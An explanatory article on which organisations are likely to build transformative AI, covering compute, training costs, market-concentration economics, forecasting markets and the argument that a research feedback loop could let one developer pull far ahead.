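# Which organisations are likely to build transformative AI, and how market concentration shapes access to it

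## Transformative AI, what it takes to build it, and who is trying

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. No system has done so yet. A fairly small number of organisations, most of them companies in the United States and China, are spending heavily on systems that might. Who gets to use such systems, and at what price, will depend partly on which organisations succeed and how many succeed at about the same time.

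### What the term means

The term goes back to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave it two definitions there. The rough one covers any AI that brings about a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. The detailed one gives three ways to qualify:

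- AI could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing the technology that drives such a change.
- AI could perform the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of world wages, for roughly what it costs to employ people.
- An AI-based technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could itself become the main driver.

Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one, though neither strictly implies the other.

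Many readers took "transformative AI" to mean a smaller change than Open Philanthropy intended, so Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*. On these measures, the change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death, the two world wars and the later waves of industrial change that people mean by a "fourth industrial revolution". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that forecasters who need a measurable definition often use a tenfold acceleration of economic growth or the automation of a large part of cognitive work.

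Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence describe what a system can do, while "transformative" describes what it causes. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines AGI as a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence as one that beats large groups of experts at virtually everything. The comparison group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.

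AI could be transformative without being AGI. Karnofsky's example is a system that lacks many ordinary human abilities but reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments well enough to speed up technology as the industrial revolution did. AGI could also arrive without being transformative. Genewein and colleagues allow that it might matter about as much as the internet or the smartphone. The organisation that builds the most general system may therefore not be the one that builds transformative AI.

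### Why there may be no single builder

General intelligence could emerge from a network of AI programs, so there may be no particular day on which somebody finishes building it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls such a network a "patchwork AGI" if no single program in it is generally intelligent. In the paper's example, one AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with tools) is assigned a financial report and splits up the work. A second agent searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, a fourth runs the analysis, and the first assembles the report. None of the four could have produced it alone. Eric Drexler proposed a similar idea in 2019, modelling advanced AI as a collection of specialised services.

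Their case is partly economic. The strongest model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper specialised ones and pay for software that routes work among them. Their case also rests on the weaknesses of individual systems, but that argument is now dated. In late 2025, Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models failed at software tasks longer than about three hours. Genewein and colleagues now list AI systems that translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and that constructed a proof for a form of the mathematical Navier–Stokes problem.

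A patchwork would have no clear moment of arrival, and credit for it would be hard to assign. It might still have few owners, because the agents in such a network may be copies of one underlying model, as Tomašev and colleagues note. Thousands of firms could then assemble the patchwork while a handful supplied the underlying models. Genewein and colleagues give another reason the arrival may be hard to date. They expect that a series of large changes across many fields may describe the future better than a single step.

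### The inputs

For now, the main route to such systems is through frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains these models, whether it is independent or part of a larger firm.

The main physical input to transformative AI is compute, the processing capacity used to train, test and run models. Compute comes from specialised chips, mostly Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. These chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the research group Epoch AI counts about 20 million of these units sold worldwide by the end of 2025. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) identifies four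 properties that set compute apart from the other inputs, such as algorithms, which people can memorise and take elsewhere: outsiders can detect large installations, owners can exclude users, anyone with the records can count chips, and few firms supply them.

AI chips run in data centres, which need electricity. The largest data centre in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle. It has about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware, more than the roughly 800 megawatts the city of San Diego draws on average. The capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of such capacity costs about $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Most of the money comes from hyperscalers,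 the companies that own very large data centres, such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle.

Electricity supply also limits which countries could host the AI industry. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* projects that AI data centres in the United States will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of American generation and 2.5% of Chinese, but 25% of Japan's, half of France's and 90% of Britain's. A mid-sized country could host one or two giant sites, but hardly the whole industry.

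Models learn from data such as text, images, code and, increasingly, the output of other models. Genewein and colleagues say a shortage of good data could be an obstacle, but suggest that developers may get round it fairly smoothly by training on data their own systems generate. Generating that data requires chips, so obtaining training data is partly becoming another use of compute.

Companies compete hard for researchers, who choose which ideas to test. Epoch AI recounts that in 2025 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta offered top researchers enormous pay packages and hand-delivered soup to them. Public data on research staff is much poorer than public data on chips. Epoch AI broke down developers' spending by category, but could not fill in the staff category for Anthropic.

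Algorithms determine how much a developer gets out of each chip. Genewein and colleagues combine three yearly trends. Hardware gives about 1.5 times more compute per dollar, investment in hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3. Multiplied together, they give

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

which the report rounds down to a tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". The algorithmic factor is the largest of the three, and also the one that spreads most easily to rivals, through publications, rumours and the study of released models. Chips still matter here. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that some innovations take a great deal of computation to develop, for instance when the only way to test an idea is to train a large model with it. AI itself now contributes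 to this work as well. If a developer's AI speeds up the research that produces its next AI, the result is a research feedback loop.

All of this comes together in a training run, the long computation that sets a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the cost of a run with a simple formula:

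cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

A training run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 11 million chip-hours on chips that peak at about 10¹⁵ operations per second, if they reach a quarter of that peak. At a rental price of $2.25 per chip-hour, the run costs about $25 million.

The final training run accounts for a small part of what developers spend on research compute. Denain and Wu estimate that it made up 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent in 2024. For two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), they found 22.6% of $141 million and 12.3% of $216 million. The rest paid for experiments, generated data and models that were never released. Three companies are a small sample, and the error bars on each are wide. Still, the cost of the final run understates the cost of discovering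 how to make a frontier model, perhaps by a factor of ten.

Inference means running a finished model to answer requests or do work. A developer may sell the model to anyone, limit it to users whom the developer or a government has approved (restricted release), or keep it for work inside its own organisation (internal deployment). Each use draws on the same chips as research. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and less than a third of it went on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The company said it didn't have enough compute to meet customer demand. A developer with this shortage has to divide its chips between serving customers and developing its next model.

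### Owning compute and renting it

A developer that rents compute avoids paying up front for chips and buildings, but gives up some of the sole control an owner has over what to run on them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave.

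*Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) compares two figures from the filing. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By the end of June it had also signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet begun. If demand falls short, a tenant with commitments of that size carries much of the risk that an owner would.

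Some companies that rent out chips also compete with their customers. Google rents chips to Anthropic and trains rival models at Google DeepMind. A firm in that position could try foreclosure, using its control of an input or a sales channel to shut rivals out of a market. Anthropic wants more independence, and Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported plans for data centres of its own. However, under the scheme described in UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, partners provide the land, power and day-to-day operation, and Anthropic leases the capacity.

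### The possible builders

Who is most likely to develop advanced AI is a research question in its own right. The literature review *Advanced AI governance* lists it among the facts that determine which policies can work. The candidates differ mainly in which inputs they already have.

OpenAI and Anthropic are independent developers that rent. They have leading models and fast-growing revenue, and they lack chips of their own.

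Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are divisions of large firms and can draw on their parents' profits and enormous chip fleets. But they have to share the chips with the systems that recommend content and advertisements and, at Google, with cloud customers too. Microsoft and Amazon also train models, though Epoch AI could not establish on what scale.

SpaceX's AI division, formerly the separate company xAI, has its own large data centres. It probably used less compute at the end of 2025 than any of the four developers above, and SpaceX has since rented capacity to Anthropic and Google.

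Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu lead a group of Chinese developers with skilled researchers and efficient methods. Many of their models are open-weight, meaning anyone with suitable hardware can download the trained parameters and run them. But these firms lack compute. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in a single year as MiniMax and Zhipu together. Alibaba is better placed than the rest because it has a large cloud business.

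Start-ups such as Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, both founded by former leaders of OpenAI, have well-known researchers and billions of dollars from investors. They began without the customer revenue that helps established developers pay for compute.

States have tax revenue, armies, power over permits and electricity, and the authority to compel companies, but they mostly lack the computers and people needed to build transformative AI. Private owners hold most of the large AI computing systems that Epoch AI surveyed, according to ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, a RAND study (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), also places frontier research and deployment mainly in private firms.

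Universities train many of the researchers and publish ideas that everyone else uses. But even Zhipu's $216 million of research compute would strain most university budgets, and universities could not afford a gigawatt data centre.

### Measuring concentration

Economists often summarise how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). It adds up the squares of the firms' market shares in per cent:

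HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

For four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. For a monopoly, it is 100², or 10,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the 40 per cent firm contributes more than half of the total in the four-firm example. US agencies call a market highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800, according to the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*. Five equal firms would exceed that threshold, at 2,000, but six would not, at 1,667. A merger of two firms raises the index by twice the product of their shares, so merging the two smallest firms in the example would add 2 × 20 × 10 = 400 points. In a highly concentrated market, the agencies presume that any merger adding more than 100 points harms competition.

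The main difficulty in measuring concentration in AI is deciding what to take shares of. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, so an index based on computing capacity could look quite different from one based on sales of frontier models. A high score also isn't enough to identify the cause of concentration. Firms may have merged or shut rivals out, or the market may be a natural monopoly, which one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could.

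### Four views of the likely builder

Forecasts about who will build transformative AI fall into four broad views.

- A few large companies will build it, because nobody else can pay for the chips, the power and the experiments.
- One developer will pull far ahead, because its research feedback loop will run faster than rivals can copy the results.
- Governments will take over the work or direct it, because they will come to see it as too important for national security to leave to companies.
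- Many developers will be able to build it, because methods spread and costs fall until commoditisation sets in, meaning that rival models become interchangeable and buyers choose on price.

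## The view that a few large companies will build it

A developer must pay to train a frontier model before it has anything to sell, but it can then copy the model onto as many machines as it likes, and every copy works as well as the original. People who expect a few large companies to build transformative AI start from this difference in cost. If the first copy costs billions and the rest are cheap, the business should go to firms that can pay for the first and spread the cost over many customers.

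### Why size lowers costs

In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) made this case for foundation models, the large models that developers and customers adapt to particular uses. They concluded that the market for the most capable ones tends towards natural monopoly and might eventually cover the whole economy.

In a revised version, Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, separate three kinds of cost. Training the base model is a large fixed cost. Adapting it to each field, such as medicine, adds a much smaller fixed cost. Running it costs relatively little per request. If F is the fixed cost, q the quantity sold and c the cost of producing one more unit, then

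average cost = F/q + c.

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and each unit of output costs $2 to generate. A developer that sells 100 million units has an average cost of $12 per unit. The average falls to $3 at a billion units and to $2.10 at ten billion. To break even, a newcomer selling 100 million units would have to charge four times as much as a rival selling a billion.

The same arithmetic explains the term "natural monopoly". One firm that produces q units spends F + cq. Two firms that split the same output spend 2F + cq between them, because each has to develop a model. The single firm spends F less, whatever the quantity. Economists call such costs subadditive. Vipra and Korinek wrote that one producer would be the most efficient arrangement, since training several large models for the same tasks duplicates costs. They added that a sole producer would have a great deal of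 market power.

There are also economies of scope, meaning that one firm can serve several markets more cheaply than separate firms could. The same model can plan a holiday and check code. A company that sells to hospitals, law firms and programmers pays for the base model once, while a specialist rival has to develop its own or rent someone else's.

### Compute, data and talent

Korinek and Vipra trace most of the growth in fixed costs to compute. By the estimates they cite, the compute used to train frontier models grew about fourfold a year over 15 years, and spending on it about threefold. Developers were willing to spend this much because scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves when trained with more compute, made very large investments less risky. In 2024 Korinek and Vipra thought that the trend, if it simply continued, could lead to trillion-dollar models by the end of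 the decade. They also pointed out that it must eventually slow, because no sector can grow faster than the whole economy forever, but most organisations would be priced out long before then.

Data favours large firms too. Google and Meta can train on material from their own platforms, and xAI on posts from X. Firms without such platforms were losing access to data that used to be free. About four-fifths of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting programs, according to a survey that Korinek and Vipra cite. Developers can replace some of the missing data with generated data, but only if they have spare chips to produce it.

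Researchers tend to join the organisations that have the chips, so an entrant usually has to hire people away from a leading developer and pay them extra. The share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022, which leaves fewer people in universities to train new researchers. Developers also publish less than they used to. In 2023, OpenAI withheld the size and design of GPT-4, citing competition and safety.

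"Large companies" in this argument has to include companies with large backers. OpenAI and Anthropic started small, but Microsoft had put close to $14 billion into OpenAI by late 2024, and Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, invested in Anthropic. Elon Musk's xAI, the most striking new entrant, had a model among the top three within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that the market was open to anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts", though very few people could spend what Musk spent.

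Larger companies have absorbed staff from some start-ups that couldn't keep up. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal with the start-up. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google DeepMind with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of staying at the frontier played an important part in all three deals.

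### How many rivals a market can support

Several firms can survive despite falling average costs if prices stay far enough above running costs for each firm to recover its fixed cost. A standard model from industrial economics gives a rough estimate of how many.

Suppose customers spend a fixed total S, whatever the price, and n equal firms each decide how much to sell. A firm that sells one more unit gains the price p, but the extra supply also pushes down the price of everything else it sells. The net gain works out at p(1 − 1/n). Each firm expands until this gain equals c, and at that point it keeps a fraction 1/n of its revenue after running costs. Since its revenue is S/n, it earns

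(1/n) × (S/n) = S/n²

before fixed costs. New firms enter as long as S/n² is at least F, so the market supports about √(S/F) of them, rounded down.

With S = 400 and F = 25, the market supports four firms. Each earns 400/16 = 25, just enough to pay for its model. If a fifth entered, each would earn 400/25 = 16, which is 9 less than its model costs. The table shows the results for other values of S and F.

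| Market revenue (S) | Fixed cost per firm (F) | √(S/F) | Firms that survive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 25 | 4 | 4 |
| 1,600 | 25 | 8 | 8 |
| 400 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 800 | 100 | 2.8 | 2 |
| 1,600 | 100 | 4 | 4 |

Revenue has to quadruple for the number of firms to double, because each new firm takes customers from the others and lowers everyone's margins. If revenue doubles while fixed cost quadruples, half the firms disappear even though the market has grown. Korinek and Vipra raise the same concern that rising investment requirements reduce the number of developers a market of a given size can support, though market growth counteracts this. They did not know whether investment requirements or the market would grow faster.

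So far F has been a given, but the economist John Sutton argued in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that in some industries firms choose it. If customers go to the better product, and firms can improve their products by spending more on research or advertising, a larger market makes it worthwhile to spend more. The extra revenue then pays for increased spending by the existing firms as they compete, and need not attract new ones. In the table, this is the move from the first row to the last. Sutton compared 20 food and drink industries across six countries and found that the lowest levels of concentration fell as markets grew in industries with little advertising, but that even very large markets could stay concentrated if firms advertised heavily.

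Frontier AI seems to fit Sutton's mechanism, since scaling laws imply that developers can improve their models by spending more on compute. Spending has escalated. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the five largest American technology firms invested $400 billion in capital in 2025, and forecasters expected $660 billion in 2026. Much of that pays for cloud services and for running models, so the totals overstate the cost of developing them.

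Anthropic's accounts show fixed costs more directly. It spent about $6 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, excluding compute used to serve customers, so its fixed costs are roughly $12 billion a year before salaries. Under the model above, four such rivals would need customers to spend $192 billion a year (4² × $12 billion). OpenAI's annualised revenue was a little over $25 billion in March 2026. Either developers expect a far bigger market soon, or there are more of them than the market can support.

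The formula also depends on how firms compete. If rival models are interchangeable and their sellers keep undercutting each other, the price falls to c, nobody recovers F, and eventually the losers run out of money. Korinek and Vipra thought that competition in late 2024 was close to this, with prices that barely covered running costs. They compared it to the early years of online platforms, when many companies entered and lost money for years before a shake-out left one or a few. Falling prices are therefore weak evidence against the view that a few companies will end up with the market. Differences between models push prices up, because a firm can charge more for something distinctive.

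### RAND's test and the replies to it

In 2024 three researchers at the American research organisation RAND turned the natural monopoly question into a checklist. Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk (2024), in *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, drew up general criteria, described how developers produce models, adapted the criteria to that process and applied them to the market of the time. They looked at pre-trained models such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The criteria were:

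- product homogeneity, or how far buyers can substitute one model for another;
- economies of scale;
- sunk costs, which a firm cannot get back if it leaves the market;
- network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it;
- economies of scope.

They counted chips, training data and research as fixed costs, and treated the compute for inference as a less significant variable cost.

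Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, cite the RAND study among the works behind warnings that AI may well be a natural monopoly. They mainly criticise two legal scholars, Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, but they object that all these works predate reasoning models and DeepSeek's cheap open-weight models. Much has changed since then, and applying the criteria now gives different results.

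On scale and sunk costs, Goldstein and Salib accept that training is expensive and asking a question is cheap, but they argue that a fixed cost is large or small only relative to its market. In their example, OpenAI spends $1 billion on training and about $5 billion on inference, and takes in more than $10 billion. If a second firm duplicated the training, the total cost of serving those customers would rise from $6 billion to $7 billion. That is wasteful, but a modest fall in prices would more than make up for it. However, the $1 billion is a speculative figure for training one model. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and Anthropic now spends far more. With realistic fixed costs, the case for many rivals is much weaker than their example suggests.

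Inference has also become harder to treat as a minor cost because, according to the OECD, AI agents use much more computation per task than chatbots did. When c is large, spreading F over more customers matters less, and the textbook case for natural monopoly weakens. Goldstein and Salib illustrate this with a factory that makes table-tennis balls. If one factory can supply the whole world, it is a natural monopoly. But if it is running at capacity and people still want more, a second firm may be able to build the next factory more cheaply than the first firm could. An AI developer with no spare chips is in a similar position to the firm whose factory is full.

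This doesn't necessarily help small developers. Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta (2026), in *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition*, argue that the cost of each use gives an advantage to companies that own several stages of production or can subsidise AI from another business. Google is such a company. Large firms could dominate even if the market fails the test for natural monopoly.

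Leading models were close substitutes when RAND did its study. In the November 2024 ranking that Korinek and Vipra used, people who compared answers without a fixed marking scheme preferred OpenAI's best model to Google's about 55% of the time and to Anthropic's about 58% of the time. Chan and colleagues add that customers use several AI products side by side, which makes it less likely that a single product will capture the whole market.

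Network effects are the least convincing of the five criteria. A ChatGPT user gains little directly when somebody else joins, but Narechania argued that more users produce more training data, which improves the model and attracts more users. Korinek and Vipra accept that this happens but do not think user data is the main source of improvement. Goldstein and Salib go further, arguing that developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and adjusts according to the results. The scarce input is therefore well-designed practice tasks, which a developer can build without many customers.

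Goldstein and Salib's main argument is that competitors can imitate the leading models at much lower cost. OpenAI reported spending over $100 million to train GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024, DeepSeek reported training a better one, V3, for just over $5 million. They expect more of this because the compute needed for a given result has been halving about every eight months, and because performance rises slowly with compute, so a model nearly as good as the best costs far less. If they are right, the leader can charge monopoly prices only briefly.

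The $5 million figure excludes the research that made V3 possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure excludes research too, and that others can now repeat DeepSeek's work without paying for that research again. This is a fair point about price, but it has less bearing on who builds transformative AI first, because a firm that reproduces last year's best model for a twentieth of the price is still a year behind. Goldstein and Salib themselves place only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI at the very front.

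Imitation might even reduce the number of firms at the frontier. Suppose copies arrive so quickly that frontier developers collect only half the revenue they otherwise would. In the earlier example, S falls from 400 to 200. Since √(200/25) is about 2.8, the frontier then supports two firms instead of four. Many more firms could do well behind the frontier. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek expected a similar pattern, with very few leaders and intense competition among everyone else.

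### What has happened to the market since 2023

The early prediction of market concentration was wrong at first. In September 2023 Vipra and Korinek described a market in which GPT-4 had a clear technical lead. By November 2024 sixteen developers had models that surpassed the original GPT-4, and Korinek and Vipra opened their revised paper by calling competition fierce. Sales spread across companies more slowly than technical ability did. At the end of 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models, together received 69% of spending on generative AI, and Google received 7%.

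The OECD found 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. The number of developers with a model that offered the best performance at its price rose from two to eight in three years, and a model typically held that position for only a few months. Yet the OECD calls the market "highly oligopolistic", meaning that a few sellers dominate it, and attributes this to the cost of entry. These findings are compatible because a cheap, fairly good model can be the best at its price without being near the best overall. Eight is therefore an upper estimate of how many firms compete at the top.

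Other observers in 2026 disagree mainly about which part of the market matters. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, name Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant builders of foundation models. Other researchers tracked hundreds of acquisitions and surveyed more than 300 business leaders, and found that the generative AI market was still remarkably open, according to a summary by the Harvard Business School AI Institute. Their evidence covers the whole supply chain, including the many companies that build products on other companies' models. That part of the market could be open even if only three or four firms train the strongest models.

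### What forecasters expect

Forecasters mostly expect a large company to be first, though their forecasts are for AGI and not transformative AI. In 2025, 61 people had answered *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus. They gave Alphabet a 34.6% chance, OpenAI 21.2% and Anthropic 18.2%. By June 2026 the question had 78 forecasters, who gave Alphabet 33.1%, Anthropic 26.4% and OpenAI 21.6%, or about 81% in total. In late October 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave an 87% chance that a for-profit corporation would develop the first AGI and an 11% chance that a government project would.

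These forecasts are weak evidence. The question about for-profit corporations had 129 forecasters and the one about governments had 97, compared with about 1,900 for the date of the first general AI system. The forecasters chose to take part, and nobody can check their record on this kind of question because AGI does not exist yet. They probably look at the same product releases and rankings as everyone else, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

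The favourite changes with the site and the wording, too. A copy of the play-money Manifold market *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* had OpenAI and Microsoft ahead in November 2025 with 29%, followed by Google with 24%, Anthropic with 12% and governments with 9%. The Information reported that two Manifold markets had Google DeepMind as the favourite. The market that favoured OpenAI concerns who will publicly reveal AGI rather than who will develop it. If nobody has revealed it by 2030, the market resolves in favour of whoever has made the most progress, so its prices partly reflect who traders think will be leading in 2029.

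Such estimates depend heavily on when people make them. In about 2020, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker, gave roughly a 40% chance that a company not yet founded would develop transformative AI, 40% that an existing company would, and 20% that universities, national laboratories or others would. The manager reasoned that the technology might be decades away and that technology companies come and go, and put the chance of a new company at only about 20% if the technology came within 20 years.

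The manager was right to leave room for newcomers, even though Alphabet now leads the list. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and had 26.4% by June 2026. Newcomers have less room today, because the median Metaculus estimate for the first general AI system is November 2030, which would give a company founded now about four years to catch up. Anthropic also had investment from some of the largest technology companies, which fits the view that builders need large backers.

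### What has to be true for this view to hold

This view assumes that the strongest models will keep requiring a very large outlay that nobody can avoid by waiting. If a cheap new method produced transformative AI, a university or a small start-up might be able to afford the compute to build it. Falling costs alone don't make this possible, as long as the leaders spend their savings on still larger models.

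This view also requires revenue and fixed costs to grow roughly in step. If revenue grows substantially while the cost of competing stays the same, more firms can enter. If costs grow faster than revenue, the few companies may shrink to one or run out of money. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 56% chance that OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic will have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. Revenue on that scale would make the $192 billion market in the earlier calculation plausible if fixed costs stopped rising, which they have not done so far. Until revenue catches up, investors have to cover the difference. *Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development?* (Parker, Miller and Levaunt, 2025) leaves open whether private investors could fund ever larger models or whether governments would have to help. If governments ended up paying, companies might still do the work, but they would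 have much less control over it.

Enough customers must also be willing to pay extra for the best model. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026) describes the share of the market that "good enough" AI will take as very uncertain. A company that wants help with routine letters has little reason to pay for a model that can do original research. If most demand is for routine work, frontier developers will have to recover their costs from fewer customers or from using their models internally.

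Finally, the leaders have to stay fairly close together. Korinek and Vipra warn that a research feedback loop could put one developer so far ahead that even well-funded rivals would no longer matter.

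## The view that one developer will pull far ahead

The leader among three or four closely matched developers can pull far ahead if its AI does much of the research behind its next AI. Its lead would then widen by itself.

### Where the idea comes from

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what this would mean for the first project to reach superintelligence. He defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. A lead of a few months might be enough, because the leading project could use that time to block the others. The result could be a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with only one effective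 decision-maker at the highest level.

Many people found this view unrealistic. Daniel Kokotajlo summarised their objection in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. They argued that sudden jumps in technology are very rare, and that one project is unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. They therefore expected AI to spread among many projects through trade and theft, as the technology of the Industrial Revolution did, and coalitions to form against any frontrunner. But Kokotajlo thought one project could gain a decisive advantage even if progress was gradual. One reply to the point about coalitions is that the second to tenth most powerful countries could also unite against the most powerful one, but usually don't.

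In 2024 Korinek and Vipra made an economic version of the argument. They warned about the research feedback loop, which they called an "intelligence feedback loop", but said the warning holds only if further progress does not become difficult too quickly. Their version requires much less than Bostrom's, since a company can monopolise the best AI without controlling the world.

By 2025, forecasts had put dates on the idea. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) describes two influential works by former OpenAI researchers that projected AI would improve itself to superintelligence. *Situational Awareness* projected this by the end of the decade, and *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and others, projected it in 2027. In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company uses its best models to speed up its own research, and a Chinese competitor steals one of them. Dario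 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

The research organisation Forethought has studied the mechanism in more detail. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked whether automated AI research could keep accelerating through better software alone, without more chips. Davidson and Houlden then simulated this in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. Their main inputs are the initial speed-up from automation, the returns to further research, how much further software can improve, and how much work AI researchers duplicate when many run in parallel. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse call for institutions to prevent an extreme concentration of power, for instance by spreading data centres across democratic countries and keeping frontier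 AI available to many parties.

### How a lead would grow

The research feedback loop starts when a company's researchers use their newest model to write code, propose experiments and analyse the results. If that model is better at this work than rivals' models, the company's research goes faster. The next model arrives sooner and is also better at research, so the lead grows. Better models also attract customers and investors, whose money buys more chips. The company can use the chips to run more AI researchers, test more ideas and train larger models.

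*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) represents these steps as a network in which every link has an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of its elasticities. Suppose that 1% better algorithms make AI 0.5% more capable, and that 1% more capable AI speeds up the discovery of algorithms by 0.6%. The loop then has a strength of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Existing algorithms also affect new discoveries directly, because researchers build on them. If this effect adds 0.4, the total is 0.7. Without extra people or chips, progress accelerates only if the total is above 1, so here it would slow down. If AI became useful enough to raise the 0.6 to 1.4, the total would be 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 1.1, and progress would speed up.

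The loop through revenue and chips takes longer. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop obviously already operates within individual companies, since a firm with better AI can afford more compute.

### The data loop is a different mechanism

The data loop that Narechania described depends on customers, whose use of a model produces training data for a better one. The research feedback loop can run without customers, so a developer could keep its best model to itself and still benefit from it.

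Korinek and Vipra cite the economist Joshua Gans's finding that a data loop can favour firms that are behind if the value of additional data falls quickly enough as a firm collects more. The leader then gains much less from its next million conversations than a smaller rival gains from its first million.

A theoretical result from January 2026 points the other way. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, model several equal developers whose data grows with use and gradually goes stale. They then give one developer a tiny advantage and calculate whether it grows. In simplified form, it grows if

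On this view, a developer with a better model gains extra data, which it can use to improve the model further. The developer pulls ahead if (extra data from a better model) × (extra quality from more data) > (speed at which quality gaps close) × (speed at which data goes stale).

If the left side is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 and the right side is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, the left is larger and the market tips towards monopoly, even if no firm shuts out its rivals. If data goes stale faster, raising the 0.5 to 0.7, the right side rises to 0.14 and the advantage fades.

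The proof covers small differences between nearly equal firms, so it shows that equality is unstable but not how far ahead the leader gets. The term for closing gaps is also a problem, because elsewhere in the paper the same parameter makes lagging firms' models lose value faster, which should widen gaps. A strong enough data loop can plausibly tip a market, but the exact threshold deserves little weight.

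### When research accelerates without more chips

Eth and Davidson's question comes down to one number, r. Each time the total research effort so far doubles, the efficiency of AI software doubles r times. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If r is exactly 1, doubling the effort produces just enough extra researchers to make the next doubling take the same time. Above 1, each doubling comes faster than the last. In this simple case,

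time for the next doubling of efficiency = time for the last one × 2^(1/r − 1).

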